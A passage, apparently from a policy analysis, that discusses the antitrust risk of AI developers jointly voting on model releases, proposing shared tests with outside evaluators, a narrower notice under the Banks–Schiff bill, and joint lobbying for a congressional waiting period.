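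Open meetings and published minutes would do little to reduce the legal risk of the release vote, since the risk comes from the agreement itself. The members could replace the vote with a published set of tests and leave each company to decide when to release its model. An outside evaluator could report the results, so that customers and governments could see whether a company had ignored a bad result. The distinction between sharing tests and agreeing on releases would also matter for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI if its tests began to determine release dates.

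The Banks–Schiff bill would help this entry most, but probably only if the entry were narrower. The notice required by the bill must describe a specific risk and the scope of the restriction, so a delay for models that can help design a biological weapon would fit better than a vote on every new model. Without the bill, developers can still jointly ask Congress for a mandatory waiting period. US law generally protects joint lobbying even when competitors would benefit from the result, and a waiting period set by Congress would also apply to companies that have not joined the library.
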